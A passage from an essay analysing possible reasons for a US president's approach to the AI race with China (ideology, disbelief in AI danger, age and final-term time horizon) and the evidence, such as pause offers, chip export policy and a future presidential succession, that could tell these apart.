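Ideology fits the kinds of restraint Trump would accept. He signed a voluntary accord and agreed to a channel between two governments, but rejected all international regulation. Ideology explains the chip policy less well, because export controls are a heavy form of regulation.

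Disbelief in the danger may matter as much as any of these. Trump told an audience in September that robots were not going to take over the world. If he meant it, he could prefer speed even with a long horizon and no rival, because a leader who puts the risk below 3% would reject the five-year delay at almost any age.

The strongest argument that Trump's time horizon matters is that he can't stand again. He has less reason than a first-term president to worry that voters think AI is moving too fast, and research on wars suggests that final-term leaders do behave differently. But his party still has to face those voters, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted that the party lost ground in the November midterm elections. Trump also signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019, when he was 72 and had a re-election campaign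 ahead of him. So he wanted the US to lead before he reached his final term or his eighties, although few people then thought that leading carried a risk of catastrophe.

A leader's short tenure may do more to weaken agreements than to cause the AI race. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump will leave office in a little over two years. If the Chinese government gave up something valuable in return for his promise, it might have to negotiate again with a president who hadn't made that promise.

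### Evidence that would tell them apart

A real offer to pause would be the best test of why a leader is racing, especially if China proposed pauses of several lengths and allowed quick, reliable inspection. A leader who races only because his rival does should be willing to accept a long pause once he can see that the rival has stopped. An old leader hoping for a treatment might accept six months but refuse five years. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would refuse both, unless he got something else in return.

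A president's chip policy could show whether he cares more about finding a cure or winning the AI race. If advisers told him that restrictions on China were delaying medical research and he relaxed them for that reason, that would suggest he wanted treatments soon, whether for himself or for patients in general. If he kept them, national advantage evidently mattered more to him.

The change of president in January 2029 will be a rougher test. If a much younger president who can seek re-election keeps the same policy towards the same Chinese competitors, then Trump's age and final term probably weren't the main causes. If the policy changes, we would have to check whether the new president also had different donors, beliefs about the danger or views on China. We can't separate all of these causes using one succession, but the briefing papers might help by showing whether officials promoted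 speed to the president as a way to beat China, enrich the country or keep him alive.
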